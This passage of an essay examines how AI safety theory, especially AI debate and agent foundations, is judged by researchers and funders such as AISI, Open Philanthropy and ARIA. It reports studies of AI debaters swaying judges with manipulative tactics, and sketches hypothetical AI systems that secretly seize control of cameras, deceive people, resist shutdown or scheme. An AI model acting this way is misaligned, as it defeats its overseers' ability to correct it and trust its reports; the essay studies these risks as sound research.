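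Results with newer models are mixed. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = .068). A judge therefore needs some ability before debate helps it, and the theorems don't establish how much a real judge needs.

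*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could sway human judges. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories. In some versions, one side used a manipulative tactic, such as jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2).

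The order of speaking seems to have mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two suspects.

This is a problem for debate, but the experiment was a severe test in some ways. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The theory relies on the opponent having a chance to point out manipulation, but the opponent had none here because they left its speeches unchanged when they added a tactic. They also didn't train any debaters, so the experiment can't show whether training would produce these tactics.

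| Assumption | Result that needs it | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater can find the mistake | 2018 | Often false in Barnes and Christiano's debates |
| The judge answers the final question correctly | All three | Style swayed the judges in Liu and colleagues' study, though they judged whole debates and not one small step |
| Someone can write out the whole argument in steps people can check | 2023 | Not tested in these experiments |
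| The honest debater has a stable argument | 2025 | Not tested in these experiments |

Researchers could test stability without building advanced AI. They could take questions that experts have already settled, break the experts' arguments into steps, and work out how many steps would have to be wrong to overturn each conclusion. If a single wrong step could overturn most of the arguments, as it can a mathematical proof, the 2025 method would reject many true answers. Its safety guarantee would still hold, but few people would want to use it.

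### When judges err and training falls short

Debate could fail even if all the proofs are correct, because their assumptions could be wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They argued that debate should work once judges are good enough, but that experiments would have to show whether people are. If people aren't, a panel could replace the single judge, or researchers could train judges and learn which questions they judge badly.

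A panel of judges helps only on questions that most people would judge correctly. If each judge has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of people share a wrong belief about the answer, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The effect of speaking order may be easier to fix. Irving and colleagues suggested holding each debate twice, with the debaters swapping places, or having both speak at once.

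Later theorists have not solved the problem of shared errors. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if human judgements are wrong on some set of questions, and the 2025 paper also leaves systematic human error to future work. Any method that learns from human judgement has this problem, but debate may make it worse because it rewards AI systems for winning the judge over. The theorists reply that the opponent has an equally strong reason to expose a trick, but this works only if the judge heeds the opponent. In the detective experiment, judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it less often than other judges (48% against 63%), but only 30% of judges identified it.

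Training may also stop short of optimal play. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to spot lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They pointed to the success of self-play in games such as Go, but knew of no theory that guaranteed it would settle on optimal play. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael later reported that training language models to win debates through self-play improved judges' accuracy. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that play was close to optimal.

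The 2025 theorem is a clear improvement because it allows a margin of error instead of requiring perfect play, but the margin can be tiny. In the tree with 13 levels and a ρ of 1.5, for example, the largest reward in any round is 1 point. To guarantee that Alice answers more than 90% of questions correctly, training must bring both debaters within about 0.00007 points of their best possible scores, and Alice must have a suitable stable argument for all but about 0.007% of the questions.

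Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could at least tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked. The score falls below a known threshold if she lacks arguments of the right kind. But the final part of that score comes from the judge's verdicts. If Alice has learned to exploit a bias that the judge doesn't notice, her score could stay above the threshold while her answers are wrong.

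## What criteria do researchers propose, and who is able to apply them?

Researchers can test some of debate's assumptions on volunteers and existing AI models. Most formal theory in AI safety can't be tested this way yet, so theorists have proposed other ways to tell whether their work is going well. They disagree, partly because they expect theory to serve different purposes. Every proposal also requires someone to judge relevance, and few people are well placed to do that.

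### Theories that connect and definitions that hold

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She starts from plausible assumptions and sees what kind of theory they lead to. She counts richness, fit with other fields, explanatory power and practical usefulness each as evidence that the theory is on the right track. For example, she accepts the assumption that agents maximise expected utility partly because it follows from a few natural conditions, but more because a large body of work, including game theory and reinforcement learning, relies on it.

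Part of Kosoy's programme is to prove how quickly an agent can learn to do well in an unfamiliar environment. She uses the example of a password to show that this depends on more than how much the agent has to find out and how many steps it needs to get from one situation to another. Suppose an agent has to enter 20 binary digits and learns only at the end whether they were all correct. The password contains 20 bits of information and takes 20 steps to enter, but guessing it takes about half a million attempts on average. The theory therefore needs a different kind of guarantee, one that isn't based on those two quantities alone.

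When people ask Kosoy how one of her subproblems bears on AI safety, as they often do, she answers that every basic question about agency does. She argues that an AI system lacking some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect people from other AI systems, and that a system with that aspect is probably unsafe if nobody understands why it has it. Because this argument applies to every basic question about agency, it can't help anyone choose between two of them. Her signs of a good theory are more useful, though a theory can show some of them and still be wrong. For example, Kelvin's theory of knotted atoms was wrong even though it was mathematically rich and closely connected with the physics of fluids.

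In 2022, John Wentworth, another theorist, gave a different reason for studying agent foundations. He wanted definitions that still work when a capable system is trying hard to exploit the gaps in them. One of his examples is a device that might leak a secret by radio. Ensuring that the signal has no correlation with the secret isn't enough to prevent a leak. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device transmits the secret's square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, is better because when it is zero, no analysis of the signal can reveal anything about the secret.

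Wentworth hoped to find robust definitions of the concepts that AI safety depends on. A reviewer can apply this standard by looking for something that satisfies a definition but defeats its purpose. Utility indifference fails this test because an agent can satisfy it while building machines that ignore the shutdown button. But a reviewer who finds no counterexample may not have looked hard enough.

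### Looking for a story of failure

*My research methodology* describes how Christiano works by alternating between proposing a way to train AI systems and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the proposal, even if he doubts it would happen. ARC, the research centre he founded, says this approach lets researchers consider many ideas quickly without building them. It also says they may miss methods that would work thanks to some structure in realistic AI models.

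In one of the proposals he rejected, an AI system predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. In his story of how this could fail, the system understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show something better than any real future.

Christiano examines the stories as well as the proposals. In one, an AI system learned to predict everything by simulating atoms, and nobody could translate its model into ideas people understand. He then noticed that such a simulation was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the same problem arose when he supposed that the system used a simpler model that was still unfamiliar to people.

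A critic said that the same complaint would defeat every proposal, because nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns. The reply was that a story has to describe how something bad happens, which excludes the general complaint. People can still disagree about which stories are plausible, and Christiano admitted that he stretched the word "plausible" a long way.

He would count the work as a success if he found a method that survived the search, and he put the chance of this at 25–50%. A general explanation of why every method fails would also count, because it would show which assumptions about the world a working method needs.

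### Problems that have not appeared yet

Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers gain knowledge, compared their task to curing a disease that nobody has caught yet. They can't collect samples or test drugs. He argued that they should borrow methods from any field that can help and explain how each is supposed to produce knowledge about systems that don't exist yet.

Shimi compared the power-seeking theorems with smoothed analysis, the study of how algorithms perform on slightly altered inputs. Some algorithms are very slow on a few isolated inputs, but almost any small change to one of these inputs makes the problem easy. Shimi thought that goals which don't favour gaining power might be similarly isolated, so developers who aimed for one would probably miss.

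The comparison suggests that the argument could fail if developers are good at hitting such goals, or if their errors are small, because the theorems count every rearrangement of the rewards, including extreme ones. Both objections are easier to discuss than a general complaint that the theorems are unrealistic. Shimi's advice makes a paper easier to judge, but it doesn't include a standard the paper has to meet.

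### Rating research areas

In 2020 Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much they might help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. He separately scored each area's educational value, meaning how much someone worried about such catastrophes would gain by studying it. Agent foundations scored 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, the highest of any area. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, scored 8 for helpfulness and 6 for educational value.

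He rated agent foundations highly as education because it did the most to challenge faulty assumptions. Agent foundations also shows how high the standard has to be. If people or AI systems perform an operation a million times, being 55% sure that none of them ends in disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. He gave a low score for direct help because a better understanding of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people. He thought work aimed at real ethical problems could still be extremely helpful.

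Critch also scored neglect, by which he meant a lack of technical progress rather than a lack of publicity. He gave agent foundations 9 out of 10 for 2015 and 8 for 2020, and expected 7 in 2030. His corresponding scores for interpretability were 8, 6 and 2. A funder who accepted all his numbers might pay young researchers to study agent foundations for a year or two and then move to something else.

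Some of the scores depend on non-mathematical forecasts, such as how companies will decide when to release a system. Critch gave research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research would mostly lead to earlier releases. A commenter replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case better research would also make the released systems more reliable. Reviewers who disagree about this could rate a paper on reliability very differently even if they agree about every theorem in it.

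### Where the criteria disagree

| Researcher | Reason for the criterion | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Good theories connect and explain many things | Is the theory rich, and does it fit with what people know in other fields? |
| Wentworth | Capable systems exploit loose definitions | Does the definition hold when someone tries hard to get around it? |
| Christiano | A method should work even in bad cases | Can anyone tell a plausible story in which it fails? |
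| Shimi | Nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist | What kind of knowledge does the argument provide, and how could it be wrong? |
| Critch | Research can help directly or by educating the researcher | Who will use the result, and what will its author learn? |

Debate, as proposed in a 2018 paper that Christiano co-wrote, does badly by his standard because obfuscated arguments give a dishonest debater a plausible way to win. It does much better by Kosoy's criterion because it connected AI safety with a well-developed part of computer science, and the discovery of its flaw led to two further theories. The flaw should matter more than the resulting research to a company deciding whether to rely on debate, but less to a student choosing a research topic.

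Christiano's test can't be applied to some work. Kosoy has proposed "ambiguous online learning", in which a program can give several answers at once. Asked to identify a mushroom, for example, it could name two species. Roughly, the answer counts as correct if one of the names is right and the program had no way to rule out the other. This extends an established theory of learning, which counts in its favour by Kosoy's own criterion. But it isn't a complete proposal for training a safe AI system, so researchers can't tell a story about how such a system goes wrong.

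### Would an experiment do more good?

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought theory should be judged against experiments. In an online discussion in 2022, she wrote that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover was experimental, whether measured by hours or by credit. Among researchers who shared her view of the problem, she was usually more excited about those running experiments. By this standard, a theorem has to be worth more than whatever else its author could have done with the time.

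Cotra did value some early theory, such as the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an AI system can be highly capable whatever its goals are. She thought such work had helped to identify the problem, whereas logical induction was an attempt to solve part of it and seemed much less valuable. She expected even the early work to end up with a modest share of the credit, like founders who own about 10% of their company once it has grown large. The main theory that still excited her was ARC's, and she pointed out that she was married to ARC's founder.

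Another participant answered that five years of experiments had mostly made AI systems more capable and had made almost no progress on safety. This person agreed that experiments would eventually matter a great deal, but saw few useful ones to run at the time.

Cotra's claim about the total doesn't settle where one more researcher should work. Suppose experiments will deserve 95% of the credit and theory 5%, but only 2% of researchers work on theory. The average theorist then deserves about two and a half times as much credit as the average experimenter. Neglect makes a successful result more valuable but no more likely, so the next theorist might still add very little if the good questions are already taken or if people avoid theory because it is hopeless.

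Kosoy used the argument from neglect in an interview with Petillo. She wanted both theoretical and experimental research but thought theory had fallen behind, so extra effort should go there. She also argued that nobody can safely extend a trend without knowing what causes it. She said that researchers who experiment on today's AI systems are looking one step ahead and could miss a cliff three steps away. Theorists don't have to wait for future systems, because algorithms are mathematical objects that they can study before anyone runs them.

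The point about trends is strong, since some failures may appear only in systems too dangerous to test. But a theory predicts such failures only if its assumptions hold for those systems. Kosoy also acknowledged that deep learning works because real-world data has general properties that nobody has managed to describe mathematically. Discovering those properties will probably take experiments as well as proofs.

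She described three ways her theory could eventually help. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design a new kind of AI that they understand from the start. Failing that, they could copy ideas from simple algorithms they have proved safe. Capabilities researchers have already done something similar, modelling deep Q-learning on simple Q-learning, which has a mathematical theory. This third way is the least demanding, but the safety proof for a simple algorithm doesn't carry over to a system that uses the same ideas.

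Christiano agreed with much of Cotra's view. He thought theory had about an even chance of producing no major insights. Even if he found a very good method on paper, he expected the practical work to need far more investment than the theory. He still wanted to start with theory, because he could reject bad ideas quickly on paper, but he thought other people should run experiments at the same time.

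### What experiments and proofs leave open

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check has a number that should go up, such as an AI model's score at predicting text. In ordinary science, people rely on experiments and on formal methods such as proof. In what he called conceptual research, which includes most philosophy, people can only check the work by thinking and arguing about it. He classed the theory of agency and the formalisation of safety concepts as conceptual research.

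Proofs are among the easiest things to check, but whether the definitions capture the intended question is a matter for argument, at least until someone can test them. Debate needs proof checking, experiments and argument. Lean can verify a theorem about debate, and experiments with volunteers can show how often judges fall for a trick. Neither can establish that winning over a judge is a good model of supervising a system far more capable than people.

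Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if tests will come too late for the decision that depends on it. Funders had to judge debate as a safety method almost entirely by argument in 2018, but they can now look at experiments. The same work can therefore become easier to evaluate as AI improves, but its first funders have to decide before then.

Carlsmith thought humanity had a fairly good record of evaluating science and a weak one for conceptual research, where disagreements tend to last. A commenter thought his three groups were a distraction and that only the ease of checking mattered. The commenter argued that perceptive scientists often work out the truth from indirect hints, then collect evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with continental drift. Philosophers can't collect evidence like that, the commenter said, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold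 them get senior jobs and hire others who agree. Carlsmith accepted that ease of checking was what mattered in the end, but he wanted to know what causes it.

Carlsmith's main concern was AI systems that do safety research. People judge research partly by its contents and partly by where it came from. Someone who knows that a colleague is careful and honest can put some trust in an argument they have only skimmed. They have less reason to trust an AI system, which may have learned to write whatever reviewers like. The shortage of people who can judge relevance therefore becomes more serious as theorems get easier to produce. Carlsmith suggested automating the experimental side of safety research first, then using it to find out how far people can trust AI systems on questions that only argument can settle.

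### Outsiders and insiders

Outside experts have no stake in agent foundations and can say frankly that a result is easy or badly motivated. But they usually have only a few days to read a paper that grew out of years of discussion, and they may never have thought about how advanced AI could go wrong.

Insiders know which earlier ideas failed and why a strange definition is there. But they also have careers and friendships in the field, and almost all of them decided that the subject matters before spending years on it. Their approval is therefore less informative than it looks, even if they are all honest. In a small field, approval can also sustain itself, because if good research is whatever respected researchers like, newcomers gain respect by producing more of it.

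Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, became one of alignment theory's harshest internal critics. He wrote that alignment theorists often use words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their work from refutation. He also found it suspicious that many of the field's central ideas make no testable predictions until AI starts to become dangerously powerful. He knows the field well, but since he changed his mind, he may be as invested in his new view as others are in the old one.

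When Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer, assessed MIRI in 2017, few AI researchers outside MIRI had become strong advocates of its work on describing ideal reasoning. He counted this against the work, because he would have expected more support if it had been good basic science or had applied to systems like those of the time.

How much a lack of strong advocates should count against a theory depends on how likely good work was to attract them. If 60% of promising theories and 20% of unpromising ones attract strong advocates, someone who gave a theory a 25% chance of being promising should lower that to about 14% when none appear. But if the theorists write so obscurely that only 20% of promising theories and 10% of unpromising ones attract strong advocates, the estimate should fall only to about 23%.

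Dewey had some evidence that obscurity wasn't the main reason. The 2016 reviewers generally described the papers' aims thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. Outside researchers also took up other topics that MIRI promoted, including corrigibility and how to give AI systems the right values. If MIRI's reputation and writing style had been the main obstacle, researchers would presumably have avoided those topics too.

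Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. MIRI had also worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and he was fairly sure that this work was a major step forward in philosophy. Yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He kept his high opinion because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously examined the work thought well of it, and because he had seen no good objections. He attributed the general lack of interest to social barriers and poor communication.

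Dewey didn't make the same allowance for MIRI's work on ideal reasoning, because he had no similar endorsement from people who had studied it closely. His reasoning is consistent, but it suggests that the judgment of a few careful readers should count for more than the number of advocates. By that standard, the one very positive review of logical induction that Open Philanthropy cited later that year deserved considerable weight.

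He also gave some weight to insiders' views. He thought MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, so he put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was above 1%. That is a reason not to dismiss a theory completely, but it does little to help a funder choose between two theories with equally thoughtful defenders.

### Making reviews fairer

Predictions made before a review can help if they distinguish between the possible explanations for its result. Soares's 2016 forecasts did little to distinguish them, because he expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not the work was good. Asking a theorist and a sceptic to predict something they disagree about would be more useful. Suppose the theorist gives a 70% chance that an experimental team will use a certain definition within three years, and the sceptic gives 10%. If a team does use it, an undecided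 observer should multiply the odds that the theorist is right by seven. The prediction has to concern the intended use, since other theorists might adopt a definition that never helps anyone build a safer system.

Researchers could also say in advance what would make them give up. Under Christiano's method, they give up on a proposal once they find one plausible story of how it could fail. Dewey, a sceptic, similarly said that serious attempts to apply complete theories of reasoning to existing AI systems were most likely to change his mind. It is harder to set such a condition for theories meant to clear up confusion. Kosoy reasonably says that failing to build a rich theory would probably teach researchers something too, but without a deadline nobody can say when the attempt has failed. A funder could ask for a specific result by a set date, though applicants who want the money have a reason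 to promise something easy.

Another remedy is to have one reviewer check the mathematics and another judge its relevance. Open Philanthropy came close to this in 2016, but its advisers' doubts about relevance depended on how they thought people would build AI. A reviewer could state that forecast separately. Suppose two reviewers agree that a theory has an 80% chance of helping if advanced AI is built on explicit reasoning, and a 5% chance if it comes from deep learning. One thinks the two routes are equally likely, so she puts the theory's overall chance of helping at 42.5%. The other gives explicit reasoning a 10% chance and gets 12.5%. Without the separate forecasts, this difference would look like a disagreement about the theory.

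A participant in another online discussion suggested competitions in which assessors compare two anonymous safety proposals and decide which one deals with each problem better. Hiding the names would reduce the influence of reputation, although in a field this small the assessors might recognise the authors anyway. The format suits rival methods, such as two versions of debate, but it would work badly for a new definition, which may have nothing to be compared with.

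Specialist conferences and journals can set their own standards, as the founders of ITCS did, and find reviewers who already know the background. These reviewers should be good at telling which of two papers on agency is better. They are less likely to ask whether anyone needs either paper, because most of them have already decided that such work is needed. An editor could add one reviewer who trains or tests AI models, and ask what that person would do differently if a paper's theorem were true. If the answer is "nothing", that would be discouraging but not conclusive, since the theorem might matter only for systems that nobody has built yet.

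## What do funders ask of theoretical proposals today?

Several funders now publish the criteria they use to choose AI safety proposals. Theorists usually compete under the same criteria as people who run experiments on AI models, so they have to explain a theorem's purpose to readers who may never check its proof.

### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other public, commercial and charitable funders. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 received grants, or about one in 13 of all applications. Total funding grew from about £15 million at the launch to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

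AISI's *How to apply* sets out five criteria:

| Criterion | What applicants have to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem, and a contribution to the project's aims |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected results that fit the time and budget |
| Innovation | A new approach or perspective that goes beyond small improvements |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs, and a plan for getting them to people who can use them |
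| Team capability | Relevant experience, a good track record and a reasonable budget |

According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass all five criteria. An outstanding mark for innovation therefore couldn't make up for failing on actionability. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and it accepted research papers as outputs. But when an applicant asked which criteria mattered most for the shortlist, AISI mentioned relevance, feasibility and practical impact first, then technical soundness and novelty.

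The first stage of the application left little room for mathematics. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the outputs and timetable, and 200 for the budget. It also scheduled the shortlist for only a week after the deadline. With 800 applications to read in that week, reviewers could judge an applicant's argument for pursuing a theorem but would have had little time to check the theorem itself.

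Shortlisted applicants then spent several weeks improving their proposals with a researcher chosen by AISI, who did not sit on the final panel. This addresses one weakness of the 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers, in which outside readers had to work out alone why anyone wanted the results. A theorist could find out which parts of the argument made no sense to an informed outsider and still have time to explain them.

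### The theory AISI wanted

AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists fields roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. They include complexity theory, economics, game theory and learning theory, which AISI's *Learning Theory* recommends for understanding why a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere.

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for both guarantees and impossibility proofs. Many of its problems come from prover-estimator debate, the 2025 version of the debate method. The existing proof relies on a procedure whose running time grows exponentially. AISI suspects that the exponential growth is unavoidable, and invites researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. With either result, researchers would know whether to keep looking for a faster procedure.

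AISI also asks whether the method uses the right definition of a stable argument, and how to define an honest answer when no debater can be sure of the correct one. It would welcome even a "galactic algorithm" for estimating the chance of rare failures, meaning one that is faster than its rivals only on inputs too large for anyone to use. So AISI doesn't expect every theorem to lead directly to working software.

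AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* gives an example of a theorem that needs new assumptions. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied how to pay someone when you don't know everything they could do. He found that the best contract pays them a fixed share of what they produce, such as 10% of sales. The result assumes that no action can severely harm the employer. That may be reasonable for a salesperson, but an AI system might be capable of sabotage. AISI wants to know which arrangement is best when sabotage is possible, given that stricter limits also make the system less useful.

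The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris were among the first grantees. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users, and what changes if its designers can make it forget things. AISI's short description of the project mentions no experiments. A Stanford project led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli combines theory with experiments. It uses a training method designed to reach different solutions with known probabilities, and the researchers will test whether this helps them steer real models towards safer behaviour.

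In the same announcement, AISI promised a second round would open in summer 2026. A later version of AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research in early 2025. It planned to spend $40 million and had more available if the applications were good enough. Its guide described 21 research areas, with stars for its favourites and daggers for areas where it would set a high bar. Eight areas have stars in the summary it posted online (Open Philanthropy, 2025), and seven of those are mainly experimental.

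The eighth is the problem Wu and Hilton worked on, estimating how often a model will do something extremely rare by studying its internal activity. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the full guide, calls this a favourite for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. Researchers can start with behaviour that is just common enough to count. If a model misbehaves once in a million tries, 100 million samples should contain about 100 cases, so a theorist can compare a new method's estimate with the observed rate. Passing such tests gives researchers some reason to trust a method before they apply it to behaviour too rare to count.

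Another theoretical area, inductive biases, has neither mark. These are the tendencies that lead training to produce one solution when many would fit the data. Open Philanthropy was interested, for example, in whether training is likely to produce a model that schemes against its developers. Applicants had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions, and to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. Open Philanthropy preferred experiments on current models wherever experiments could answer the question. But it thought theory might become more necessary as AI improves, because there would be more possible situations to search and more reason to distrust what AI systems report.

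Most agent foundations research would fall under "conceptual clarity", which Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger to show that the bar was high. This area includes work on what agents are, how to recognise them, and whether a system's goals are separate from its beliefs. Open Philanthropy set a high bar because it thought the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and because, it admitted, it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It advised anyone considering several areas to choose a different one.

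The first reason is a criticism of the research, but in the second the funder says it might not recognise a good idea. A theorist it turned down would therefore learn little about the quality of their idea.

The guide also includes an area for completely new plans for making superintelligent AI safe. This area is marked with a dagger in the full guide but is unmarked in the online summary. Applicants needed a record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and had to explain how their plan would prevent or avoid scheming if everything went well.

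### Two funders that want theory to meet practice

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, includes several questions that theorists have worked on for years. It asks what it means for an AI system to be misaligned, when describing a system as having a "goal" helps people predict its behaviour, and which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice. It also notes that most of the work so far on methods such as debate has been theoretical, and that models are now capable enough for useful experiments, which Schmidt Sciences wants to encourage. A proposal for another version of debate with no plan to test it would probably be a poor fit for this agenda.

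ARIA, the British research agency, funds theory as part of a larger engineering project. Its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the same ideas as guaranteed safe AI and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's theorists have to provide a common mathematical language for describing software, machines and uncertain surroundings, so that AI systems can help people write specifications and check proofs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, compares the most ambitious version of this to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. The theorists mainly produce definitions, but these have known users because other teams are building software on them.

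The programme has changed direction twice since it began in 2024. ARIA had planned to award £18 million through a competition to a non-profit that would train AI systems to use its verification tools, and had paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition and put the £18 million into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, wrote that AI was improving faster than he had expected. He thought AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and said he would probably have rejected every team.

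ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that it was feasible for developers to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each action against a specification. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. By then the programme had no more money to award for tools, including theory. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

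### A definition, three theorems and no experiment

Suppose a researcher called Priya wants funding for a new definition of goal-directedness. She chooses an outcome and a list of altered situations, then scores a system by the share of those situations in which it still achieves the outcome. For example, she might test a simulated robot that delivers parcels to a front door by blocking its usual path, moving the parcel or changing the weather. If the robot still delivers the parcel in 90 of 100 situations, it scores 90%. A robot that only repeats memorised movements would score much lower.

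She has three theorems:

- If someone tries to switch the robot off in 20 of the 100 situations, a robot that scores 90% will deliver the parcel anyway in at least half of those 20. It fails only 10 times altogether, so even if every failure is among the 20, it succeeds in the other 10.
- Two systems that behave identically have the same score, however differently they work inside.
- No program can calculate the exact score of every possible system.

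Priya's proposal does well on feasibility under the Alignment Project's criteria. Her aims are clear, she needs little money, and she can probably finish within the 6 to 24 months that AISI recommended for most projects. She can also argue that the work is relevant. One of the project's two main questions is how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and it helps to know what counts as an attempt. On innovation, she has to show what her definition adds to earlier ones. The second theorem won't help much with this because it follows directly from scoring only behaviour.

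Actionability is her weakest point. A paper is an acceptable output, but she also has to say who would use it. The third theorem shows that developers can't have a perfect measuring tool for every system, but it doesn't give them an alternative. She could improve her chances by adding a result about how many situations a tester must sample to get a good estimate, and naming a team that wants to use it.

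The decision might also depend on which description of "actionable" the reviewers used. AISI asks on its website for outputs that can contribute to real-world applications, policy or the development of safe AI, and in its application guidance for outputs that fit its research priorities. A better definition of stability would clearly meet the second description, because AISI had asked for one. Priya would have to persuade reviewers that her definition meets a similar need.

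Her lack of experiments would not rule her out at Open Philanthropy, because research on the nature of agency belongs under conceptual clarity, where a connection with experiments is desirable but not required. But she needs a strong record in philosophically difficult work, and the dagger on this area means that reviewers start out sceptical. If she presented the project as a study of inductive biases, which has no dagger, she would be ineligible because that area requires evidence from real neural networks.

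The proposal would be better with an experiment that tests whether a robot's score in situations without an off switch predicts what it does when there is one. The first theorem doesn't need an experiment, since it is only arithmetic about situations in which someone has already watched the robot. Priya could train 50 robots, score each of them in 80 ordinary situations, and then see whether the high scorers are more likely to resist being switched off. This would suit Schmidt Sciences' question about when "goal" is a useful description. If the score turned out to predict nothing, a funder would have little reason to pay for a fourth theorem.

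### Does anyone pay for difficulty or quantity?

None of these published criteria rewards a hard proof or a large number of results. Open Philanthropy's 2016 questionnaire included a test of difficulty for theory, but its 2025 guide does not. Priya's three theorems would count for no more than one good theorem. AISI asked applicants to list only their five most relevant earlier outputs.

Proving a difficult result can help a theorist indirectly by strengthening their track record. But difficulty can count against a proposed project, because a funder that asks for feasible work has to consider the chance that the theorist will never find the proof.

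Another AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, comes closer to assessing what a grant adds. According to AISI's *Grants*, the fund offers up to £200,000 per project and looks for research that would not happen without the money.

### Is "actionable" fair to slow theory?

The best argument for demanding actionable research is that research can arrive too late to help. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work and would then have a 20% chance of making advanced AI safer, while a smaller project needs two years and has an 8% chance. If there is a 60% chance that dangerous AI is at least ten years away and a 95% chance that it is at least two years away, the theory has a 12% chance of helping in time and the smaller project has a 7.6% chance. If AI then improves faster than expected and the chances of having that much time fall to 25% and 90%, the theory's chance of helping drops to 5% and the smaller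 project's to 7.2%. A funder would then be right to switch to the smaller project, even though the theory is as good as before.

This was partly ARIA's reasoning. Dalrymple said that if AI was going to change society sooner, his programme had to make a difference sooner, and that work in information technology produces results faster. Applicants can also reasonably expect to answer to their funders. Asking who will use a result is a mild demand, and a theorist who has no answer may not have thought much about the intended question.

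However, people often can't tell in advance who will use a theory, as the reviews of MIRI's delayed-feedback paper showed. Requiring every proposal to describe its path to practical use favours people who are extending something that already works. It also makes an applicant who writes "I don't know yet" look worse than one who invents a user.

Shorter timelines don't always favour practical work. ARIA cancelled a machine learning project because faster progress meant companies would probably do the work anyway, and it put the money into tools that included theory. AI systems that find proofs quickly could also cut the time needed to develop a theory from ten years to three. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust in the results will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully. If she is right, good definitions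 will become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce.

The demand seems fair if a theorist can meet it by naming the next person who would use the result, even if that person is another theorist. For example, a proof that prover-estimator debate needs exponential time would be useful because it would save other researchers from looking for a faster version. Requiring a product or a policy by the end of the grant would be unfair, but AISI's willingness to accept papers and impractical algorithms suggests that it didn't intend this.

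Grant length may be a bigger obstacle. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and planned to pay monthly, after receiving reports on agreed milestones. A theorist like Altair, whose work on agent foundations had already taken more than three years, would have to win several grants in a row and have something useful to report for each one.
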